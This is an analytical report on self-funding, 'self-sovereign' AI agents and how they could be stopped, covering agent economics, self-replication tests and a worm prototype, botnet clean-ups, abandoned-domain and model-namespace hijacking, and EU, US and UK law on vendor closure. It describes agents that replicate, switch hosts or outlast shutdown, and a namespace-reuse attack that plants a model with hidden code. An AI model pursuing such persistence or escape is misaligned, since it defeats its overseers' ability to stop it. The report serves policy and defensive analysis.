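*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources it needs to run and acts without ongoing human participation. The paper describes four levels on the way to self-sovereignty.

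At Level 1, the agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and money. The sponsor can shut it down by stopping the process or revoking its credentials.

At Level 2, the agent controls its own money and expects to earn at least as much as it spends:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs, in order, are model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. A Level 2 agent still runs in one place, so its host can shut it down however much money it has.

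A Level 3 agent can start copies of itself on other machines, and it persists if new copies appear faster than anyone removes them. A Level 4 agent can also change its own code and strategy when a platform changes its rules or it loses a source of income, so it would keep running even if its developer abandoned it.

Qu and colleagues conclude that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and they find little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. Most attempts rely on a single source of income, usually a meme coin (a cryptocurrency whose price depends mainly on attention). *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of work combining agents and blockchains, likewise puts agents that support themselves with their own blockchain revenue among the least developed areas.

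Qu and colleagues nevertheless consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, because all the necessary components exist. An agent would only need to make a profit in one narrow field, or some of the time, and the cost of running it is falling. They cite a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects successfully, but models have improved a lot since.

Better and cheaper models may help an ownerless agent less than this suggests, because they also help its competitors. If the agent can do a job for a few cents, so can a customer's own agent, and the price of the job will fall towards the cost of computing. An ownerless agent also has to compete with companies that can sign contracts, refund customers and build a reputation.

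### What happened to Automaton agents

The best-known attempt of 2026 is Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program for creating self-funding agents. A developer who posts as Sigil announced it in February. When someone first runs it, the program creates a wallet, uses it to register with the Conway Cloud service, and takes a starting instruction from its creator. It then decides what to do, acts and checks the result in a continuous loop.

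The agent's behaviour depends on its credit balance, which has four tiers. In the "normal" tier, it uses a leading model. In "low_compute", it switches to a cheaper model, runs its checks less often and drops non-essential tasks. In "critical", it makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of income. In "dead", the balance is zero and the agent stops. An agent that does well can start another, with its own wallet and starting money.

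Conway Research also gives every agent rules that the agent cannot edit. These rules forbid harm, fraud and spam, even if obeying them means the agent runs out of money. The project's documentation includes no test of whether agents obey the rules when their credit is low. This matters because, as Qu and colleagues warn, an agent that pursues revenue may find that illegal work pays better.

The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported more than 18,000 registered Automaton agents within days of the launch, though that number doesn't show how many earned anything or kept running. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at scale. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the whole project because such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI.

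The few accounts of actual runs are discouraging. vmxd's *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real* describes a user's 14-day run of a project it doesn't name, but whose pitch matches Automaton's. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model calls and earned nothing. It wrote unsolicited sales proposals and compiled lists of prospective customers. vmxd, who had read the code, thought the engineering was good but that a wallet only solves the problem of spending money, not earning it.

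Another agent, Fortune Cat, had about $7.61 left after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, according to Tiphis's post *Surviving as an AI Agent*. None of the 371 short-lived worker agents it had started were still running. The post, presented as the agent's own writing, lists ways of earning money that "actually work" but gives no income figure, and it ends with a request for tips.

### What happened on Spore.fun

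Spore.fun is an older experiment, launched in December 2024 by Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a company that rents out sealed hardware. Each agent runs inside that hardware, issues its own meme coin and posts on the social network X to attract buyers. The proceeds pay for its computing. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring with slightly different settings. If the coin doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down.

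Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months and interviewed two of its developers. The agents issued coins, paid for computing and reproduced as designed. They produced 13 offspring over four generations, but by May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000 from speculation on its coin. That would cover $30 a day for more than ten years if the agent could sell its holdings at that value.

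The agents also needed human help. Automated traders wiped out one generation by buying up new coins the moment they launched, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice. X can suspend automated accounts, and it requires a phone number from anyone using its developer tools. The developers kept a kill switch that could end any agent. Hu and Rong's findings contradict Hu and Long's later use of Spore.fun as an example of agents with "no human able to reach in and stop them".

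Investors have reason to doubt claims of autonomy more generally. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* reports on research covering more than 1,900 projects. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded on their own, although their tokens were together worth over $3 billion.

### The agent that was supposedly self-employed

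A popular story from 2026 seems to show an agent supporting itself, though Enterprise DNA warned that the story came from a single thread on X. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and left them alone. Five ran out of money, but one, called Sami, was still running five months later.

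Sami's own blog posts contradict the claim that it was self-employed. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026) reports that Sami started on March 27, 2026, with $600 and 27 days to become self-sustaining. By day 79, it had spent about $2,370 and earned $50, all from one job building a bot, according to *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife).

The spending figure may be too high. It equals 79 days at $30, but *What $15 a Day Buys You*, by samiopenlife, gives the budget on day 58 as $15 a day. If the budget doubled after that, the total would be about $1,500. The original $600 and the $50 of income would still have covered less than half of that, so someone must have kept paying.

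Sami's difficulties were mostly with other people's platforms. One publishing site banned its account and another suspended it, without giving reasons. A marketplace for agents rejected all of Sami's bids, and a second produced no jobs. An agent with a working model and a funded wallet can still be unable to reach customers.

In *I gave my AI agent $50*, the owner itsMeBennyB (2026) reports a better result, saying that the agent sold packs of prompts (ready-made instructions for AI models) and bought its own computer, a Mac Mini. An agent that owns its computer doesn't have to rent one, but someone still has to provide electricity, an internet connection and somewhere to put the machine.

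Owners and agents wrote most of these accounts themselves, and people are more likely to write about unusual results, so the accounts can't show what share of agents fail. They do suggest that in the first half of 2026, finding paying customers was harder than building an agent that could pay its bills.

### How long does the money last?

If an agent's costs and income stay constant, and it spends more than it earns, its remaining time is

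days left = balance ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

Suppose an agent has $60. It spends $4 a day on model calls and $1 on its server, and earns $1 a day. The numbers here and in the table are invented, except the 90% saving on model calls, which Tiphis reports for switching to smaller models.

| Situation | Balance | Daily cost | Daily income | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | $5.00 | $1.00 | 15 |
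| Someone gives it $20 | $80 | $5.00 | $1.00 | 20 |
| It switches to a model that costs 90% less | $60 | $1.40 | $1.00 | 150 |
| It switches models and gets the $20 | $80 | $1.40 | $1.00 | 200 |
| It switches models, but its income halves | $60 | $1.40 | $0.50 | 67 |
| It keeps the old model and starts a copy that earns nothing | $60 | $10.00 | $1.00 | 7 |

With a cheaper model, the agent's income covers most of its costs, so a $20 gift keeps it running for 50 extra days instead of five. If it earned another 40 cents a day, it would break even and could run indefinitely. Copying itself shortens the time it can run unless the copy finds work.

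An agent with enough savings doesn't need to earn anything. In Hu and Long's design, spending from an endowment is limited to its investment yield. At an assumed yield of 4% a year, an agent costing $1.40 a day would need about $12,800, and one costing $30 a day about $274,000. Many people could leave $12,800 to an agent in a will. Long-lived agents may therefore be more likely to come from inheritances than from success in business, although prices could rise and investments could fail. Who would own such an agent is a separate legal question.

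Running out of money also usually pauses an agent rather than ending it. Sami stopped whenever it had spent its daily $15 budget and resumed when the budget reset at 7 a.m. Tokyo time. Anyone can refill an empty blockchain wallet, even years later.

The agent can then restart only if its program, memory and private key survive somewhere and something detects the payment and starts the program. If the host has deleted the only copy of the key, nobody can spend the money. Confirming that an unfunded agent has ended therefore requires checking that its files and keys are gone, as well as its money.

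### Who can still cut the agent off?

An agent that relies on a hosted model can lose access if the vendor retires the model or refuses the agent's requests. Automaton's documentation lists hosted models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but also Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Many hosts can run an open-weight model, so an agent that uses one does not depend on the model's maker.

An agent without an owner or a vendor still depends on someone's hardware. A single specialised chip at $3 an hour costs $72 a day, far more than Sami could spend. A small agent would have to buy answers from a host that shares its chips among many customers. If that host refused to serve it, the agent could go to another that offers the same model, provided it noticed the problem and had the money and software to switch.

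Automaton agents are in a weaker position because Conway Cloud sells them their machines, model access and web addresses. If Conway Research closed, its agents could lose all of these at once, as Moxie robots lost their servers. To keep running, an agent would have to set up elsewhere before the shutdown.

An agent that holds a stablecoin also depends on the coin's issuer. Fortune Cat pays for its computing in USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle, which can freeze the USDC at any address. Sealed hardware doesn't prevent this, because the agent would still have its key but couldn't spend the money. It could hold a cryptocurrency without an issuer, such as Bitcoin, but a sudden fall in the price could cost it months of savings.

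Hosts and payment companies therefore have considerable power over self-funding agents, whether or not they should use it. Qu and colleagues argue that such control can make these agents rarer but cannot eliminate them, since an agent could spread across several hosts and countries. This argument holds only if an agent can copy itself reliably.

### Can agents copy themselves?

In 2025, *RepliBench* tested the separate abilities that an AI system would need to replicate without human control. Its 86 tasks covered obtaining resources and model weights, setting up copies on new computers and keeping them running. The five leading models it tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. Those models are now well behind the best available.

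In 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions built a prototype computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around an open-weight model from 2025. The model ran on a single specialised chip without a vendor's service, so no vendor could cut it off. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that the copying step succeeded 88% of the time. Multiplying the success rates of the separate stages, Clark estimates that a full attack would succeed about 37% of the time.

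The researchers had given the worm purpose-built tools, including some for the copying step, so these rates don't show what a model could do alone. They also measure whether copies start, not whether they keep running. Spore.fun's agents produced offspring easily, but none of the 13 were still running five months after the launch.

Unlike Automaton and Spore.fun, the worm runs on computing power taken from other people's machines, so it has no wallet to empty or stablecoins to freeze, and the survival calculation doesn't apply to it. It can keep running as long as it takes over new machines faster than their owners remove it.

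## What does the clean-up of abandoned botnets show?

The worm in the previous section was a research prototype, but criminals and spies have released worms for decades and have abandoned some of them. Many of these worms built botnets, groups of infected computers that a person controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each infected computer, or bot, regularly contacts a server for instructions. When the controller abandons the botnet, the malicious software stays on the computers and keeps contacting the server.

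Defenders often take over the addresses that the bots contact and direct this traffic to their own server, called a sinkhole, where they record which machines connect. The former controller can then no longer send commands. But the malicious software and the security hole that let it in remain on every machine, and the software may continue to spread.

### Six years of Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. It entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but about a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. The worm disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs.

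Every day, each bot tried to reach 250 new web addresses generated by a formula. The controllers could send new orders by registering any one of them, so the defenders had to block or register them all. A group that included Microsoft and academic researchers mostly managed this from early 2009. Small errors let the controllers reach the bots twice in March and install a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The defenders kept up, and the controllers eventually abandoned the botnet.

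*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period. Because the attackers had gone, the decline in infections mostly shows how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers.

Even counting the bots was difficult. A sinkhole records internet addresses, and one computer can have many over time. A German home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than it was. The researchers used the average number of different addresses per hour. This misses computers that are switched off, but it gives a fair estimate of the rate of decline if the missing share stays about the same.

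They then fitted a two-part curve to each of 62 countries:

before the peak: bots(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

after the peak: bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

In the first part, K is the ceiling that the number of bots approaches as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint of the growth. In the second, H is the number of bots at the peak, t_P is the date of the peak and γ is the rate of decline. The second part assumes that the same fraction of the remaining bots disappears each week. The curves accounted for at least 95% of the variation in every country.

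The median decay rate γ was 0.009 per week, which gives a yearly decline of 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 37%. At that rate, half the bots are gone in about 18 months, but removing 99% of them takes nearly ten years. The decline ranged from about 23% a year in the slowest countries to over 50% in the fastest.

### Why the national centres made no visible difference

Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes to speed up the clean-up. These typically collected data on infected machines and passed it to internet providers, which were supposed to warn their customers and help them remove the software. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they measured about half the time (p = 0.54).

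With so few countries, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also told the researchers that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. But a large benefit would probably have been visible.

Most of the bots were on the networks of ordinary internet providers, so the centres were looking in the right place. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had sent the Conficker data to providers. The providers may have ignored it, because contacting customers costs money and a botnet without a controller seemed harmless. Two North American providers that warned their customers said that some ignored repeated warnings and others were soon infected again.

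Asghari and colleagues argue that leaving the machines alone was a mistake. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. This figure may be inflated because several computers can share an address, but the overlap was still 6% in a day-by-day comparison.

Automatic repairs seem to work better than warnings. At the peak, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many bots per vulnerable user as countries with low rates, after adjusting for technological development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. Finland is a more encouraging example of organised clean-up, with consistently low infection rates and a national system for notifying users since 2005. It is only one country, but its system was running before Conficker appeared.

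### The $7 address that controlled PlugX

PlugX is a spying program that Chinese state-backed hackers have used since 2008. In 2020, a group called Mustang Panda added the ability to spread through USB drives, which can carry it to computers with no internet connection. All copies of one variant contacted a single fixed internet address.

By September 2023, no server was answering at that address. Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe in *Unplugging PlugX* how they took it over for the French security company Sekoia at a cost of $7. Their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, requests came from more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, but from only 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on any one day. As with Conficker, the daily count is probably much closer to the number of infected machines.

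Anyone else with $7 could have bought the same control over those machines. PlugX encrypts its messages, but half of the key is in the program and the server supplies the other half, so an infected computer cannot verify who is sending it commands. Aimé and Meslay realised they could use this weakness to remove PlugX.

They considered two methods. The simpler one used a self-delete command that PlugX's makers had built in. The server could trigger it by sending the same single reply to every infected computer. But the command left PlugX on any USB drive that the owner had used, so the drive could reinfect the computer.

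The other method used six replies to send the computer a small cleaning program. If an infected drive was plugged in at the time, the program also removed PlugX from the drive and moved the owner's files out of the hidden folder where PlugX had put them. Aimé and Meslay called this "very intrusive", because it rearranged folders and deleted the files PlugX had gathered for theft. The drive might also belong to someone other than the computer's owner, and a fault in the cleaning program could damage documents that had survived the infection.

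Sekoia could have started deleting PlugX itself, but it worried about the legal consequences of changing strangers' computers around the world. It left the decision to each country's police and cybersecurity authorities, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. A government would list the networks it wanted cleaned, and Sekoia would give it access to the cleaning system for three months. The lists were necessary because a computer in one country can connect to the internet through a network in another.

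### From France to nine American warrants

The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers* reports that French authorities began the clean-up on July 18, 2024. Within hours, it had reached hundreds of victims in France and five other European countries, according to the Paris prosecutor's statement in the article.

Fewer countries took part at each step of the PlugX clean-up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infected networks, 22 expressed interest in cleaning them and ten did so. The campaign mostly used the simpler method. It sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 internet addresses, or nearly eleven per address, perhaps because many machines shared an address or because infected drives reinfected cleaned computers.

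In the United States, the FBI asked a court for permission. Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, one judge can approve a remote search of computers in five or more federal districts if someone has damaged them without authorisation. Investigators had already used the rule in April 2021, when the Department of Justice (2021) applied for a warrant to remove hackers' hidden control pages from Microsoft Exchange email servers.

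The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant sets out how the PlugX operation worked. When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and its French partners requested its internet address. If the computer was in the United States, they sent the self-delete command. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. The warrant did not let agents copy the computers' contents or change anything else on them.

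Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to keep returning to the court to explain its progress. It did not tell owners in advance, arguing that publicity would give the hackers time to change PlugX. Afterwards, it asked internet providers to notify the affected customers. By the time the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

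At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The FBI cleaned fewer than a tenth as many machines, but one machine can use many addresses, so these figures don't show what share of infected machines it cleaned. In December 2024 the FBI told the court that numerous American computers still had PlugX. Even with a working delete command, control of the server and a court's permission, the operation could reach only machines that connected while a warrant was in force.

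### Inheriting control through an abandoned name

Ordinary companies also abandon internet addresses, web domains, online storage and account names. Someone else can often register the old name and receive any requests still sent to it.

In November 2024, the security company watchTowr began looking for deleted Amazon storage spaces, called buckets, that other software still tried to use. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* describes how the company registered about 150 of them under their old names for a little over $400. The buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months. Computers on government, military and bank networks requested software updates, complete programs and other files, and an attacker who had registered the buckets could have sent them malicious ones.

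One bucket had belonged to Houseparty, a social network that closed in 2021. Requests for its app or updates still came from almost 3,000 internet addresses. A software project removed mention of another bucket from its instructions in March 2015, but people or programs were still trying to download a file from that bucket more than nine years later.

Owning a bucket did not always give watchTowr control of the computers that contacted it. Houseparty's updater, for example, installed a new version only if the original developer had signed it. An attacker could still have used the update notice to persuade people to install a malicious program by hand. Other software had less protection, and watchTowr found one script that downloaded a program from an abandoned bucket without checking it.

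watchTowr's *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes a similar experiment with tools that hackers had left on other people's web servers. Some of these tools secretly reported their location to whoever wrote them, and a few also sent the password. watchTowr bought more than 40 expired domains that the tools contacted, at about $20 each, and heard from more than 4,000 compromised systems. They included government websites in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria. The company logged the requests but sent no commands.

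watchTowr then had to dispose of the names safely, because letting them lapse again would have recreated the danger. AWS took over most of the buckets and blocked anyone from registering them again, while the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation took the domains. watchTowr returned a few buckets to their former owners, but found it hard to establish who in a large company was entitled to them.

AI models have the same weakness. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, each model's full name combines its publisher's account name with the model's own name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security research team, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model under the same full name.

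If the publisher deletes its account, programs that download the model get an error until someone takes the name. The risk can be harder to notice after a company takeover, when a publisher may move its models to the buyer's account and then delete its own. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location, so downloads keep working. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model without interruption.

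Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, both of which offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each test, they registered one of the old names and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When they deployed the model, the code gave them access to the machine hosting it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names were available to register.

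After Saraf and Balassiano told Google in February 2025, the company began scanning daily for models with missing publishers and blocking their deployment. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but do not describe a fix by either company. Developers can protect themselves by specifying a model's exact version as well as its name, or by keeping their own copy.

### What an agent's old names could give away

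If the start-up behind the furniture maker's purchasing agent closes and the furniture maker runs the program itself, the program may still depend on names that the start-up controlled or chose.

| Abandoned name | What the agent uses it for | What a new holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up's web domain | Email address for the supplier accounts | Reset the passwords and order timber |
| A storage bucket | Downloading its instructions each morning | Change the instructions |
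| A Hugging Face account | Loading a small model that sorts invoices | Substitute another model |
| A price-comparison site | Looking up the cost of glue | Show false prices |

Agents may be easier to take over this way than ordinary programs. An attacker who controlled Houseparty's bucket could not make its updater install an unsigned program. But an agent acts on text, so changing its instruction file might be enough. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners. The furniture maker should therefore replace these names before it restarts the program. The start-up should keep its domain registered for years after it closes, if someone remains to pay for it.

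### How far does the comparison hold?

Agents on company platforms would probably be easier to clean up than Conficker's slow decline suggests. The worm infected millions of strangers' computers, whereas an agent on a cloud service usually has an account, a bill and a lawful owner. The host can pause the agent, write to the owner and restart it if someone objects. Agents on people's own computers are more like Conficker, because no cloud host can reach them and their owners may ignore warnings.

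Deciding what to delete is harder with agents than it was with PlugX, which no victim wanted and whose copies all responded to the same command. Agents differ from one another, and one that looks abandoned may still be paying someone's rent. The American warrants also depended on a crime. The furniture maker installed its invoice agent lawfully on its own account, so police probably could not use Rule 41(b)(6)(B) to delete it. The rule might apply to an agent that had broken into other people's computers.

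A sinkhole would also have less effect on an agent. PlugX could not send stolen files to its controllers once they had lost the server, but an agent may already have a task and a schedule. The invoice agent would keep emailing customers even if every address its maker had used stopped working. To stop it, someone has to cut off something it needs for each run, such as its credentials or its model.

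Computers infected with the PlugX malware kept contacting a fixed address for years after the malware's controllers had left. A capable agent that lost its server could look for another, and one that could replicate itself might already have copies elsewhere. Botnet clean-up rates are therefore a poor guide to how long an adaptable agent could last, although most of today's forgotten agents are probably much simpler.

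PlugX's self-delete command made the clean-up possible, but only because PlugX accepted commands from whoever controlled the server's address. An AI agent with such a command would be easy to stop, but a stranger who bought an expired domain could stop it too. Requiring a digital signature would prevent this, but the command would then work only if someone still had the signing key. If a start-up kept the only copy, its customers could lose the ability to stop their agents when it closed.

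## What does the law require when a vendor or deployer stops?

The American warrants against PlugX depended on a crime, but closing an AI company or forgetting an agent is usually lawful, so the duties have to come from product and consumer law. Three European Union laws have the most detailed rules, covering AI systems, the security of connected products, and compensation for defective products.

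| Provision | What it does | Applies from | Products already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Keeps documents on high-risk systems available for ten years | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Covered only after a significant design change |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Makes providers correct, withdraw, disable or recall high-risk systems that break the rules | Same dates | Same |
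| AI Act, Article 26 | Makes deployers supervise high-risk systems | Same dates | Same |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Lets national authorities order withdrawal or recall | August 2, 2026 | Covered if they break a rule that already applies to them |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Lets the Commission request withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | August 2, 2026 | Models from before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply |
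| Cyber Resilience Act, Articles 13, 19 and 20 | Set support periods and require warnings when a manufacturer closes | December 11, 2027 | Covered only after a substantial modification |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensates injured people | December 9, 2026 | Not covered |

The first three rows have split dates because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

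The last column matters most for abandoned systems. A company could launch a hiring agent in 2026 and forget it in 2027. The high-risk rules would apply to that agent only if someone significantly changed its design, which is unlikely once it has been forgotten. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

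### Withdrawal, recall and a closed company's documents

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and deployers. A company that closes while its system still meets the rules has no duty under this article to switch it off. If a problem emerges after the company has dissolved, no provider is left to act.

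Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to keep its technical documentation, quality records and declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years after a high-risk system reaches the market. Each member state must decide how the documents stay available if a provider on its territory goes bankrupt or stops operating. If a system launched in January 2028 and its provider failed in 2030, the authorities should still be able to read the documents until January 2038. The documents describe how the system works but don't include a running copy, so they are much less useful to a customer than an escrow deposit.

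National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, can act without the provider. Under Article 79, they evaluate AI systems they suspect of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system breaks the Act, the authority gives the operator at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does not do so, the authority must take restrictive measures itself. "Operator" includes deployers, importers and distributors, so the procedure can continue after a provider has vanished.

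According to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex (2024), this power is meant only for high-risk systems, prohibited uses and breaches of the transparency rules. The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so until then the authorities will probably use it mainly for the other two. Under one transparency rule, providers of AI systems that generate text, images, sound or video had until December 2, 2026 to make older systems mark their output as artificial. An image generator whose maker abandoned it last year may have been in breach since that deadline.

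An order withdrawing a system from the market does not stop copies that people are already running. An authority could order deployers to stop, but it would first have to find them.

The Digital Omnibus also gave the European AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise one that a start-up built on another company's model. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, which could be useful just before a closure. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, but these would not deter a company with no income or turnover.

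### Can the Commission recall a model?

Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first negotiate with the provider. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring such a request.

The Commission's power under Article 93 suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because a provider can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The article covers only providers, so if the provider has dissolved, the Commission has nobody to ask. Nor can the Commission use the article to order a hosting site or a user to delete their copies.

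Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*. A company that released a model in early 2025 and dissolved in 2026 would therefore have closed before it had to comply.

### The duty to warn before closing

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and any remote processing by the manufacturer that the product needs to work. Article 13 requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Guidance the Commission adopted in July 2026 gives the same general minimum, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

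Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support will end. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later. But a software company can stop repairing an old version if users can move to the newest one for free, without paying to adapt their equipment. The five-year support rule concerns security and does not oblige a manufacturer to keep a particular AI model, or a product's features, unchanged for that long.

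Under Article 13(23), a manufacturer that is about to close and will no longer be able to comply must inform the authorities before it ceases operations. It must also inform users "by any means available and to the extent possible". Under Articles 19 and 20, importers and distributors who learn that a manufacturer has closed must give the same warning. This is sensible, because a shop may still have customers' addresses after the manufacturer's staff have gone.

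However, the Act sets no minimum notice period. Moxie's owners had about seven weeks' notice, but one day would apparently have satisfied this rule. It also doesn't require anyone to take over the remaining years of support. If a company sells a desktop agent in January 2028 and closes in 2030, its customers get a warning but lose three years of repairs. The maximum fine for breaking Article 13 is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but an insolvent company may be unable to pay it.

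Many hosted agents fall outside the Act. It covers an app that customers install and any vendor server the app needs, but it probably doesn't cover an agent that customers use only through a website. A separate EU directive on network security applies to cloud services, but generally only to those of medium-sized or larger companies. A start-up with ten employees that offers its agent only through a website could therefore fall outside both laws.

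### Who compensates people after the maker has gone?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. DataGuidance notes that the Directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the Directive covers software that customers use only over the internet.

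Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they released the product. Under Article 11, they lose this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is within their control. A company that can still send updates generally has that control. A vendor that stops repairing its agent but can still change it therefore remains liable. Once the vendor dissolves, it no longer controls the product and has no money to pay for defects that arose earlier.

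A victim may still find someone else to pay. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the whole product. Suppose a companion app tells a user to stop taking her heart medicine, and the start-up that sold the app has closed. She could claim from the model company if the fault lay in the model, but that company would have a good defence if the fault lay in the start-up's instructions to the model. She might then claim from an importer or EU representative, or in some cases from a shop or online platform, though software that came directly from a foreign website may have no importer.

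Article 8 allows member states to compensate victims through national schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states don't have to create such a scheme, so a victim's chance of compensation depends on where she lives.

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. The furniture maker would therefore get nothing for a missed timber delivery. The Directive would not obviously help people who lost GPT-4o either, since withdrawing a chatbot does not in itself make it unsafe.

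### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general federal law that sets a support period for software or requires an AI vendor to give notice before it closes. The main legal tool is the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2016, Google's sister company Nest shut down the servers behind Revolv, a home automation hub that had cost about $300, and the hubs stopped working. FTC staff investigated whether this was unfair to buyers but closed the case without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering refunds. A bankrupt vendor may have no money for refunds, and an order against it would be hard to enforce.

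In November 2024, FTC staff examined the product pages of 184 connected devices. Nearly 89% did not state how long the maker would provide software updates. The staff warned that this omission might break the federal warranty law, which requires sellers to make written warranties available before a purchase, and that misleading claims about a product's useful life might break the FTC Act. The study doesn't show how long the companies actually supported their devices.

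New York and California have begun to regulate AI companions, but neither state's law requires notice before a companion is shut down, even though that is when some users may be most distressed. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2025 addressed the end of support more directly by proposing that makers of connected devices disclose how long they will support them.

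Since April 29, 2024, the United Kingdom has required makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network to publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, with an end date. The law doesn't say how long that period must be. The rule would help a family choosing between two talking robots, but it doesn't cover an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers.

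### Three cases under EU law

The comparison below assumes that all parties are in the EU, that all the rules above already apply, and that the products are new enough to fall under them.

| Question | The vendor of a hosted agent has closed | The maker of an open-weight model has dissolved | A deployer has forgotten its agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must warn users? | The vendor, if they installed its software | Nobody, if the maker gave the model away | Nobody, unless the system is high-risk and becomes dangerous |
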